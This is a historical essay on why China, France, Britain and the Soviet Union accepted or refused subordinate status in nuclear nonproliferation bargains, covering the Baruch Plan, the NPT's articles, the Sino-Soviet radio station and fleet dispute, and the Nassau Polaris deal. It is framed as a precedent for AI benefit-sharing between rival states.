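# Why states refused subordinate status in nuclear nonproliferation bargains, and whether rivals would accept it in advanced AI

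## The nuclear bargain and what made it unequal, 1945–1968

In a nonproliferation bargain, a state gives up or limits its option of building nuclear weapons in return for reactor technology, trade, military protection or relief from pressure. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, made the first such offers. The widest such bargain is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now covers nearly every state. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most experts in 1960 expected.

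Nearly all of these bargains gave one side a lower status than the other. Most governments accepted the lower status, but China, France and India did not, and each built its own bomb. Britain also built one, then chose to rely on American missiles. The reasons for these different choices matter again because some people who fear a race to build the most capable AI systems have proposed a similar exchange, in which the leading country would share the benefits of its AI with rivals that agree to stay behind it.

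### One industry, two products

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need, or the roughly 90 per cent needed for a typical bomb. The same machines can do both, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly two-thirds of the work of reaching bomb grade. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, and its owner can then use it in new fuel or in a weapon.

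Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear weapons work at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the limiting factor in building a bomb is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Designing the bomb is easier. A country with a peaceful enrichment or reprocessing plant has therefore already overcome most of the difficulty of building one. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the United Nations, the American financier Bernard Baruch (1946) said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a working peaceful plant might need only 12 months. Anyone who gives a country much help with nuclear power therefore also gives it some help with weapons, and a promise not to build weapons places broad limits on a country's electricity industry.

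### The monopoly and the McMahon Act

Britain was the first country to start a concerted bomb programme, but it then moved its expertise into the American one, the Manhattan Project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the 1946 negotiations, describes Britain as a "junior partner" in that project. The partnership ended soon after the war. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act, allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also banned the export of fissionable material. Passing on secret data about weapons, bomb material or nuclear power could be punished by up to twenty years in prison if the aim was to give a foreign nation an advantage, and by life imprisonment or death if the aim was to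 injure the United States.

The Act made no exception for Britain, America's wartime partner. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in October 1952. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) had by then loosened the rule a little by allowing some restricted data to go abroad, but too late to make the British programme unnecessary.

Secrecy preserved the American nuclear lead for about four years. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a weapon by mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

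### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

While Congress was moving to restrict the sharing of nuclear information, the State Department was preparing an offer to give up the American nuclear monopoly. A board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, and led intellectually by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded in March 1946 that inspection alone would never be enough. The board proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. It also wanted those plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would be left without them if the scheme collapsed.

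Baruch presented a tougher version in New York on 14 June 1946. It kept the Authority, though with a smaller role in mining and refining, and added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control was agreed and in effective operation. A survey of raw materials, which would show foreigners where Soviet uranium was, would come near the beginning. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order of events as a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington would give up little in the early stages and could walk away partway through with little loss.

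Political scientists would call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once power has shifted in its favour. If Moscow had let the surveyors in during the first year, by the third the Americans would have had a map of the Soviet nuclear industry as well as their bombs, and only their word would have bound them to give up the bombs. Even if the promise had been sincere, Stalin had no way of knowing whether the United States would keep it. Truman could not really know either, because he could not bind the next president or the Senate.

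Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Controls would come afterwards, each state would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. For the Americans, this plan had the same defect that Baruch's had for the Soviets. The United States was demobilising its conventional forces fast and believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe, so it would not give up the bomb before controls were in place.

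In public, the Soviet Union objected that the plan was unequal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, the objection was that the plan would leave the United States with decisive superiority while the details were worked out, and would stop the Soviet programme in the meantime. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly that October that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly, which was a fair description of the plan's early stages.

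Stalin would probably have refused the Baruch Plan even if its terms had been equal. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces cables from Stalin's own papers, he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The cables show him and Molotov carefully adjusting their public position. After a Soviet scientist, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the delegation seemed to oppose any verification at all, Stalin approved a line in favour of permanent international control within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a rare private exchange in which the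 Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", a condition that even an equal system of inspection would not have met.

The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more causes than were needed to make the plan fail. The Soviet grievance was accurate and useful as propaganda, but it explains little about why the Soviet Union refused. Later refusals are harder to learn from for the same reason, since a government's public reasons for turning down a bargain are weak evidence of its motives.

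### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower reversed the McMahon Act's approach. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, he proposed that governments contribute fissionable material to an international agency, which would put it to use in medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, combine inspection with accounting for material. The agency's stockpile never became significant. Bilateral deals spread instead, in which the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to friendly countries on conditions. Congress had made these deals possible with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The rule still in the U.S. Code bars sharing restricted data with other nations until international safeguards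 exist, except under arrangements that the Act authorises.

This was a real benefit, but Robichaud writes in Asterisk that the trade also sped up the spread of the skills and plants that can produce bomb fuel. By the early 1960s many governments could hedge, which means keeping the skills and materials to build a weapon later without building one now. About two dozen still hedge. In March 1963 President John Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had just given him a list of eight likely candidates for the coming decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight later built the bomb.

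Forecasts like these led Washington and Moscow, which had agreed on almost nothing in 1946, to cooperate. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

### What the treaty gives and takes

In the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Article IX does the most to make the parties unequal. The article is mainly about ratification, but it also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and, since October 1964, China. Every other state could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it built or tested afterwards. India, which had a nuclear industry but had not tested a device, objected specifically to this rule.

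The duties differ by class. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear state make them. Article I does not limit their own arsenals. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

Article III requires only non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, anywhere under their control. In 1964 the United States had suggested that the major nuclear powers gradually accept the same inspection of their own civilian plants, but the treaty does not oblige them to. All parties must require safeguards when they export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state.

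In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", so long as a state keeps to Articles I and II, and obliges states with the technology to help those without. The word "enrichment" does not appear in the treaty, and Iran and the United States have argued for two decades over whether the right covers it. Article V also entitles non-nuclear states to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The price would exclude research and development costs, but the non-nuclear state would never own the device.

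Article VI is the treaty's only provision on the arsenals of the five nuclear states. Every party, nuclear or not, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and doesn't require the negotiations to produce a result.

Under Article VIII of the NPT, an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. Each of the five can therefore veto a change in its own privileges once it has joined, although Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The same article provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. Non-nuclear governments had won this provision and several other changes during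 the talks. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

When the General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, including France and India, according to the IAEA's published list. Communist China did not yet have a UN seat. China and France both stayed outside the treaty until 1992. Both would have entered as nuclear-weapon states, the treaty's upper class, so the prospect of a lower rank within it was not what kept them out.

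The treaty's eleven articles omit what mattered most to many governments, a security guarantee. This is a promise either to defend a state (a positive guarantee) or not to attack it with nuclear weapons (a negative one). The treaty offers neither, beyond a reminder in its preamble that the UN Charter forbids aggression. Baruch had seen the need in 1946, when he told the UN that a country giving up winning weapons needs "more than words to reassure it". In practice, protection came through alliances such as NATO and the Warsaw Pact, whose members were protected by a superpower and in exchange left the bomb to it, more or less willingly. But a guarantee has its own commitment problem, because the protector promises to risk its cities for another state's, and nobody can be sure it will keep that promise until the other state is attacked.

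### Four kinds of inferiority

Subordinate status can mean several things, and a government may mind one of them very much and another hardly at all. *Rank* is formal inequality, and the date in Article IX of the NPT is the clearest example. *Control* is about who decides how the technology is used. Under Baruch's plan, a uranium plant in the Urals would have had international managers, and the Soviet government could not have given them orders. *Dependence* is reliance on another state's supplies, as when a country's reactors run on American fuel and stop if deliveries stop. *Permanence* is about whether the arrangement can end. A state that joined the NPT in 1970 accepted its position for 25 years with a right to withdraw, which was a smaller concession than accepting it permanently.

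These features do not always occur together. If the Baruch Plan had reached its last stage, all states would have been equal in rank, since none would have had bombs, but every one of them would have been under heavy outside control. The NPT makes states blatantly unequal in rank but controls them less. IAEA inspectors count material rather than run the plants, and a member can leave. This lighter control may partly explain why so many governments could accept the treaty, though the protection that allies already enjoyed must also have mattered a good deal.

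For each government that refused, we need to establish which of the four features it objected to, and whether it refused because of the inequality or the danger. A government that minds inequality should refuse a subordinate position even if it is safe. A government that minds danger should accept a subordinate position whenever it trusts the protection that comes with it, and should refuse even equal terms if they leave it exposed. We cannot tell which motive explains the Soviet refusal, because Baruch's offer to Stalin was both unequal and dangerous.

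## China rejects joint military facilities and builds its own bomb, 1957–1964

China's motives are easier to establish than Stalin's, partly because the proposals it refused came from the Soviet Union, an ally that was already helping it towards a bomb. Some of the notes that Chinese leaders wrote only for one another are also now public, so we can compare them with what those leaders told Moscow.

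In 1958 Mao Zedong refused to share ownership of a naval radio station and a submarine fleet with the Soviet Union. A year later Moscow withheld the sample atomic bomb it had promised him, and China continued developing its own bomb without Soviet help.

### What Moscow gave

In October 1954 Mao asked Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, for help with a nuclear programme. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) recounts that Khrushchev tried to talk him out of it, saying China should spend its money on the economy because Soviet weapons already protected it. But Khrushchev needed Mao's backing in the struggle to succeed Stalin, so he offered a small research reactor. In January 1955 Mao and his colleagues secretly approved a weapons programme. Soviet geologists, physicists and equipment then began to arrive for what Moscow called peaceful purposes.

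Khrushchev offered China much more help in 1957. In June he defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao quickly declared his support. Within weeks Moscow stopped evading Chinese requests for help with weapons, and on 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on new defence technology. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that an enrichment plant processes. It also promised missiles and help in designing a test site. Shen and Xia believe Khrushchev was helping China in return for Mao's support, which fits the timing.

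Moscow limited its help, declining to hand over technical material on nuclear-powered submarines. Soviet weapons scientists who lectured in Beijing could describe only a bomb design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, concluded that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead and let China copy outdated equipment. He was probably right, but a 1951 design was still very valuable to a country with no bomb.

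The 1957 agreement was close to the opposite of a nonproliferation bargain, because the Soviet Union did not ask China to give up weapons in return for its help. The agreement left China dependent on Soviet suppliers for some years, but China would own the plants. Mao accepted that kind of dependence without much complaint.

### Who would own the radio station

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, wrote to his Chinese counterpart, Peng Dehuai, to propose that their countries jointly build a powerful long-wave radio station in China by 1962. The Soviet navy wanted the station because long-wave signals can reach submarines far out in the Pacific. The Soviet Union would pay 70 per cent of the cost and China 30 per cent, according to an editors' note to Peng's *Report, Peng Dehuai to Mao Zedong and the CCP Central Committee (Excerpt)* (1958). The whole project would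 cost about 110 million roubles.

The terms were generous, and the idea was not new to the Chinese. In the Cold War International History Project's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, the historian Austin Jersild notes that Premier Zhou Enlai had responded enthusiastically in 1956 when Moscow asked for long-wave receiving stations on the Chinese coast. China had also let Soviet forces use military depots in its north-east. Chinese officers had themselves raised the idea of a long-wave station with Soviet generals in November 1957.

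Mao objected to Soviet part-ownership of the station, but not to the station itself or to Soviet submarines using it. On 5 June Peng advised that China let Soviet experts survey sites and leave investment and operation for later. Two days later Mao (1958), in *Remarks, Mao Zedong, Concerning the Soviet Request*, approved the visit but decided immediately that China would pay for the whole station itself, in cash, even if it needed Soviet help to build and equip it. He added that the two countries could share the station once it was built, and that China would let the matter drag on if Moscow applied heavy pressure.

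Peng's formal reply of 12 June followed these instructions. Although China was poor, it offered to pay the full cost, more than three times the share the Soviet Union had asked for. It also welcomed Soviet technical help and agreed to joint use.

The next Soviet draft, dated 11 July, still had the two countries building and managing the station together. The editors of Mao's remarks think the Soviets had not understood why Beijing cared about ownership. The Chinese sent back revisions under which China would build and own the station, buy from the Soviet Union the equipment it could not make, and invite Soviet experts to help. Both navies would use the station once it was finished.

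### The submarine fleet

Before that exchange ended, a worse quarrel began over the navy. On 28 June Zhou had asked Khrushchev for help building submarines and other warships. Khrushchev was scrapping much of his own surface fleet because he thought missiles had made cruisers useless, and he wanted to discuss what kind of navy China should have. The Soviet navy also lacked secure access to the ocean. The exits from the Black Sea and the Baltic are narrow, and an enemy could watch the routes out of Murmansk and Vladivostok. China had a long coast on the open Pacific.

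Khrushchev's colleagues drafted a letter inviting the Chinese to high-level talks but never sent it. Khrushchev instead gave the message to his ambassador, Pavel Yudin, to deliver in person. Yudin, a philosopher whom Stalin had sent to China to help edit Mao's works, knew little about ships.

*The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) reconstructs the meeting on the night of 21 July from Russian archives and the memoirs of those present. Mao was in good humour until Yudin proposed that the two countries create a joint fleet, split equally between them and based in Chinese ports. "Does that mean you again intend to build a cooperative?" Mao asked. He asked who would be in charge, and Yudin could not tell him. Mao also asked whether Moscow would refuse all help if China rejected joint management.

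By "cooperative" Mao meant the four companies, in aviation, oil, metals and shipbuilding, that Stalin had made China share with the Soviet Union in 1950 and 1951. Stalin had also kept a naval base at Port Arthur and special rights in Manchuria and Xinjiang, which Mao called half-colonies. Khrushchev had won Mao's gratitude by giving all this up after Stalin's death, but now he seemed to be asking for some of it back.

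Mao summoned Yudin again the next morning and lectured him for five hours. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958) records both his old grievances and his fairly exact terms. Soviet advisers could train the Chinese navy. In wartime, Soviet forces could use every Chinese port and base under Chinese command, and Chinese forces could use Vladivostok under Soviet command. Mao said China might never use that right, but the agreement had to include it for the sake of equality. In peacetime, the Soviets could only help China build bases and train its forces. Mao would withdraw the request for submarines rather than accept shared ownership or any political condition on aid.

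Mao's terms correspond closely to the distinctions between rank, control and dependence. He accepted dependence on Soviet equipment and experts while China was learning, though he remarked that China would end up worse off if it received everything it asked for. He accepted a lower rank for China, comparing it to a student who may point out his professor's mistakes, but complained bitterly that Soviet officials treated the Chinese as a father treats his sons. He would not accept foreign control over military facilities in China in peacetime, whatever he was offered in return.

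### Khrushchev backs down

Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July to repair the damage. According to a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1958), he told Mao that nobody in Moscow had ever thought of a joint fleet and that Yudin had garbled his instructions. He said two countries could not own one fleet because two commanders could not fight a war.

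Khrushchev also conceded that China should own the radio station, but he and Mao still quarrelled over money. Khrushchev pointed out that the Soviet Union needed the station more than China did, and he offered a loan that China would have to repay only in part. Mao answered, "If you insist on assistance, then we will not build the station at all." On 3 August the two defence ministers signed an agreement on Chinese terms.

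Mao was also deliberately rude to Khrushchev. He blew smoke in Khrushchev's face and held the next day's talks beside a swimming pool, where Khrushchev, a poor swimmer, used an inner tube.

### Was it a bid for control?

Mao told his doctor that the Soviets' real purpose was to control China. The best evidence for this view is the Soviet draft of 11 July, which kept joint management of the station a month after Peng had rejected joint investment. Khrushchev's memoirs offer some support. He told Mao in 1958 that he had never raised the question of a Soviet base in China, but he recalled in the memoirs that Soviet leaders had in mind a submarine base on the Chinese coast, in exchange for a Chinese one on the Soviet Arctic coast.

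Even so, Khrushchev does not seem to have wanted power over China in general. He conceded ownership of the station within two weeks of Mao's outburst. In September, during a crisis over Taiwan, he offered to send bombers that would remain Soviet property, with Soviet crews, but under Chinese command. Pantsov and Pivovarov call this the old formula, but it was close to the rule Mao had set in July for foreign forces on Chinese soil, so Khrushchev may have learned from Mao's objections.

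Khrushchev blamed a misunderstanding. The unsent letter supports him, since it contained only a proposal for a meeting about China's navy. The two sides were certainly confused. On 21 July Zhou told Mao that his request to Moscow had included nuclear-powered submarines, and ten days later Mao agreed with Khrushchev that it had not. But Yudin spoke of joint construction or a joint fleet at three meetings, with Soviet diplomats beside him, and nobody corrected him. No record survives of what Khrushchev told Yudin in Moscow, so Pantsov and Pivovarov leave open whether there was a misunderstanding. They do say Khrushchev lied when he claimed not to have seen Malinovsky's letter about the station.

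A misunderstanding about the fleet would not explain the whole quarrel, because Malinovsky had put his radio proposal in writing and Mao had understood it. Khrushchev largely conceded the point in old age. "We underestimated the nationalist feelings of the Chinese leadership," he wrote, and he thought Mao had seen the proposal as a way of worming into China.

Mao may also have used the quarrel for his own purposes. He told Yudin to repeat his words without polishing them, so as to make Khrushchev uneasy. Yudin suspected that the Chinese had been collecting complaints in advance. Pantsov and Pivovarov add that Mao started the Taiwan crisis that August to distract the Chinese from the failures of the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for rapid industrial growth. This is doubtful, because on 31 July Mao was boasting to Khrushchev about a coming grain surplus, and by their own account he believed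 in it.

Mao was certainly performing for the Soviets in July, but he had held the same position in private for months. He told Chinese officials on 24 April that China would not accept joint ownership of the station, and he sent his note of 7 June only to Peng and eight other leaders, so he had no Soviet audience to impress either time. Most likely, the Soviet navy wanted to use the coast and saw joint ownership as a practical way to do so, while Mao saw it as a return to Stalin's methods and played up his anger.

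### The sample bomb that never came

The dispute did not immediately end Soviet nuclear aid. In June 1958, the month Peng rejected joint investment, a Soviet team under the weapons designer Evgeny Negin arrived in Beijing to explain how to make a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. On 29 September, after the quarrel over the fleet, the two governments signed a further agreement on China's atomic industry. China also received much of the naval help it wanted, despite having refused the joint fleet. In February 1959 Moscow agreed to help it build conventional submarines armed with missiles, though not nuclear-powered ones.

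The Taiwan crisis probably did more harm. In late August 1958 China began shelling islands held by the US-backed Chinese Nationalists. Khrushchev publicly promised Soviet nuclear protection, but he was furious that an ally had risked a war without telling him. Then an American-made Sidewinder missile, fired by a Nationalist aircraft, landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked to examine it, but the Chinese stalled for months and then delivered it with a vital part of its guidance system missing.

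Khrushchev now regretted the promise of a bomb. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for the model bomb, rejected the storeroom as insecure, then approved it but still sent nothing. According to a Russian account that Shen and Xia cite, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year.

In a letter dated 20 June 1959, Soviet leaders refused to send China a sample bomb (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). They were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain in Geneva, and wrote that the talks might collapse if the West learned that China was getting a sample bomb. They argued that China would need at least two years to produce bomb material in any case, so Soviet experts should keep working on its nuclear industry while Moscow found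 out what the West would agree to. If war came, they added, Soviet weapons would protect the whole socialist camp.

With this letter, Soviet aid became something like a nonproliferation bargain. Moscow offered continued technology transfers and a positive security guarantee, and asked China to wait. The letter set no delivery date and warned that once a test ban was in force, a Chinese test could give the West grounds for abandoning the ban. The Soviet Union had been testing its own weapons for a decade. If China agreed, Moscow would control the length of the wait and might well make it permanent.

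The letter also gave Beijing a good reason to distrust the guarantee. Khrushchev had broken a signed promise to an ally because keeping it would have spoiled his talks with that ally's main enemy. If he would not risk those talks for China, he might not risk an attack on Moscow to defend it. Khrushchev later gave a more personal reason for breaking the promise, saying that the Chinese were denouncing him and he was not going to hand them a bomb like an obedient slave.

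*Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* ranks the Soviet refusal of nuclear help among the most important causes of the Sino-Soviet split. The order of events suggests that the split also caused the refusal. By June 1959 Mao and Khrushchev had been quarrelling for a year. According to Shen and Xia, Khrushchev had decided, after consulting his atomic minister, Efim Slavsky, that unless relations improved, China should master the technology "the later the better".

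### China goes on alone

In July 1959 Zhou told the ministers responsible that China would start from scratch, on its own, and planned to have a bomb within eight years. The programme later took the code name 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959.

Some Soviet aid continued for another year. In the summer of 1960, as relations worsened, Moscow recalled its experts. Those installing equipment at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou left on 8 July, and by 23 August every Soviet specialist in China's nuclear industry had gone. Most took their blueprints, though a few left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

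Only nine of the thirty nuclear projects that Moscow had promised to help with were complete that September. Another nine shut down for lack of equipment or materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not mastered the key techniques. They did this while the failure of the Great Leap was causing a famine that killed tens of millions of people. China also had to build the radio station without Soviet help.

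Yet the Soviet Union had already transferred most of what China needed. It had sent 233 experts to design and build nuclear plants and helped train some 260 Chinese engineers. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without this aid, and that its withdrawal may have hardened Mao's resolve. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, called the decision to withhold the model bomb a blunder because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage. If Khrushchev had stopped the aid in 1955, he might have delayed the Chinese bomb by many years.

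### The test ban

The talks that Khrushchev had protected in 1959 eventually produced a narrower agreement. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal.

China denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly. On 15 August it disclosed the secret 1957 agreement and accused Moscow of repudiating it and refusing to provide the sample bomb.

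Unlike the later NPT, the treaty formally treats every party alike, but in practice it restricted China more than the three sponsors. The sponsors had tested hundreds of weapons and could go on refining them underground, while China had tested none and planned to set off its first device on a tower, which the treaty banned. Signing at that stage would have made it much harder to catch up, so the charge of monopoly was largely fair. The charge also suited China, which was about a year from its test and had no intention of stopping.

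Beijing also had reason to be nervous. During the negotiations in July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. But China still had no bomb, and its former protector and its main enemy had just signed a treaty over its objections.

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office. Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation* gives the yield of the uranium-235 device as 25 kilotons. The Chinese government said it wanted to break the nuclear powers' monopoly, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and proposed a world summit on destroying them all. The test came early enough for China to count later as a nuclear-weapon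 state under the NPT.

### Danger and standing

Mao wanted the bomb for both safety and standing. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes American atomic threats against China during the Korean War and again during the Taiwan crisis of 1954 and 1955. Mao approved the weapons programme in the middle of the Taiwan crisis. The United States was also keeping Communist China out of the United Nations, and the scholar Nicola Horsburgh Leveringhaus argues that Mao expected nuclear weapons to raise his country's position as well as protect it. In June 1958 he told his generals that some people said "you count for nothing" without the bomb, and that China would therefore make some bombs.

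China and the Soviet Union had been allies since 1950, and Khrushchev reminded Mao of Soviet protection in 1954, only three months before Mao approved the bomb programme. If Mao had cared only about security and trusted the Soviet guarantee, he would have had little need for his own bomb. So either he cared about standing or he distrusted the guarantee. Both seem to be true, and their relative weight is hard to judge, though after June 1959 distrust alone would have been reason enough.

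The radio station is a clearer case. A transmitter that directed Soviet submarines would have been a target for American bombers whoever owned it, yet Mao was willing to have one on his coast and to open every Chinese port to the Soviet navy in a war. He therefore accepted most of the military danger but refused to give the Soviets any ownership or peacetime control.

Even this refusal was partly about safety, because Mao saw a danger in the Soviet Union itself. Stalin's bases and companies in China were a recent memory, and a foreign power that manages one facility may later ask for more. Mao told Yudin that the Soviets thought "a few atomic bombs" let them control China. On that view, a Chinese bomb would protect the country from the Soviet Union as well as the United States, which no Soviet guarantee could do.

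## Britain accepts dependence on American missiles, from 1957

Like Mao, Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime minister from 1957 to 1963, was willing to depend on an ally's equipment but not to accept the ally's control. He bought American missiles for British submarines, and Britain, unlike China, has relied on its ally's missiles ever since.

Britain already had its own bomb and the aircraft to drop it. But Soviet air defences were improving, and a bomber that might not reach Moscow was a poor deterrent. Britain needed a missile, which cost much more than a warhead.

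### The 1958 agreement

Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The following summer Congress relaxed the McMahon Act, and the British and American governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they share information about nuclear weapons and submarine reactors. A later amendment let them exchange nuclear material and weapon parts, but the agreement does not cover complete weapons.

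Joe Pitt-Rashid, a British defence official, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that the agreement rests on Britain's standing as an independent nuclear power (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). Britain regained access to American nuclear secrets only after showing that it could build the weapon without them. The physicist Norman Dombey, in *Britain’s Nuclear Subservience*, cites minutes of the first meeting of weapons scientists in 1958. The US government seems to have declassified the minutes by mistake. At the meeting, the Americans described several of their weapons, including their size, weight, shape, yield and amount of nuclear material.

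### Two missiles that never arrived

The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records the history of the missiles as Macmillan told it to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962. He said Britain had spent about £60 million on Blue Streak, a land-based missile, before having second thoughts. Because the island was small and crowded, the missiles would have stood near towns, where people could watch them and agitators could reach them. Macmillan had told President Eisenhower that the British would "chuck it" if they could get anything else.

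In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile and agreed to buy Skybolt, a ballistic missile that the Americans were developing for launch from bombers. Skybolt was expected to keep Britain's bombers useful into the early 1970s. Eisenhower wanted a base for American missile submarines in return, and Britain gave him Holy Loch in Scotland. The Americans connected the two deals only loosely in their note, which appears in History in Pieces' *Skybolt Agreement* (2014) and welcomes the offer of Scottish ports as made "in the same spirit of cooperation". Macmillan regarded the exchange as a gentlemen's agreement.

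Late in 1962 Kennedy decided not to produce Skybolt. It was behind schedule and over budget, and Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, expected only 20 to 30 per cent of the missiles to work reliably. Britain, unlike the United States, had no other missile to use instead. Macmillan admitted to Kennedy that he had made an error of judgement and should have gone on with the British missile.

The United States had ended nuclear cooperation with Britain through the McMahon Act of 1946, and in 1962 it cancelled Skybolt, the missile Britain had planned to buy. Despite both setbacks, Macmillan asked Kennedy for Polaris, a better American missile.

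### Nassau

The two leaders met at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December. Kennedy first offered to split the remaining cost of developing Skybolt, about $200 million, and pointed out that Britain would benefit from some $450 million of American work for its $100 million. Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, objected that Parliament already knew the missile would be late, expensive and unreliable. Macmillan also turned down Hound Dog, an American cruise missile, because of technical difficulties.

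Macmillan wanted Polaris, a ballistic missile that submarines fire underwater. He said he was only exchanging a lame horse for one that could run, but Kennedy replied that these were two different races. Skybolt would have extended the life of an ageing bomber force, whereas Polaris would give Britain a new submarine force. Kennedy feared that if he agreed, France would expect the same help and pressure for a German bomb would grow.

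The argument the next morning was mostly about status. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session, Macmillan called the whole thing "ridiculous", since seven or eight British units would add little to an arsenal that could already blow up the world. He said Britain wanted them partly to keep up with the Joneses, and that it did not want to be "just a clown, or a satellite". He also mentioned that Khrushchev had threatened Britain with rockets during the Suez crisis of 1956, and that Iraq had more recently threatened Kuwait, which Britain protected. Few leaders have admitted so openly that they wanted the bomb partly for prestige, though Macmillan was bargaining and may have exaggerated both his humility and his distress.

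The American draft did not give Macmillan what he called "a British force". He said he would rather have no agreement than accept the draft, because accepting it would look as though Washington only wanted to keep the little boys quiet. Kennedy answered that American policy had always aimed to discredit national deterrents, and that he could not now say the opposite.

Kennedy and Macmillan compromised on 21 December 1962. Under their *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, published online by The American Presidency Project, the United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads "on a continuing basis". Britain would build the submarines and warheads, assign the force to NATO and target it according to NATO plans. It would use the force to defend the alliance, except where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake".

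The exception left the decision to fire with the British government, because only it could judge when the exception applied. *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* (Alphand, 1962) reports that Kennedy confirmed this reading eight days later over lunch with Alphand, the French ambassador. Kennedy said that if Britain's paramount interests were at stake, its crews would follow only national orders and would not need foreign radio systems. In a crisis like Suez, he said, Britain could threaten Moscow with Polaris even if the United States was not directly involved. Kennedy had reason to describe the terms generously, because he was trying to interest France in similar ones, but the text of the British agreement supports his account.

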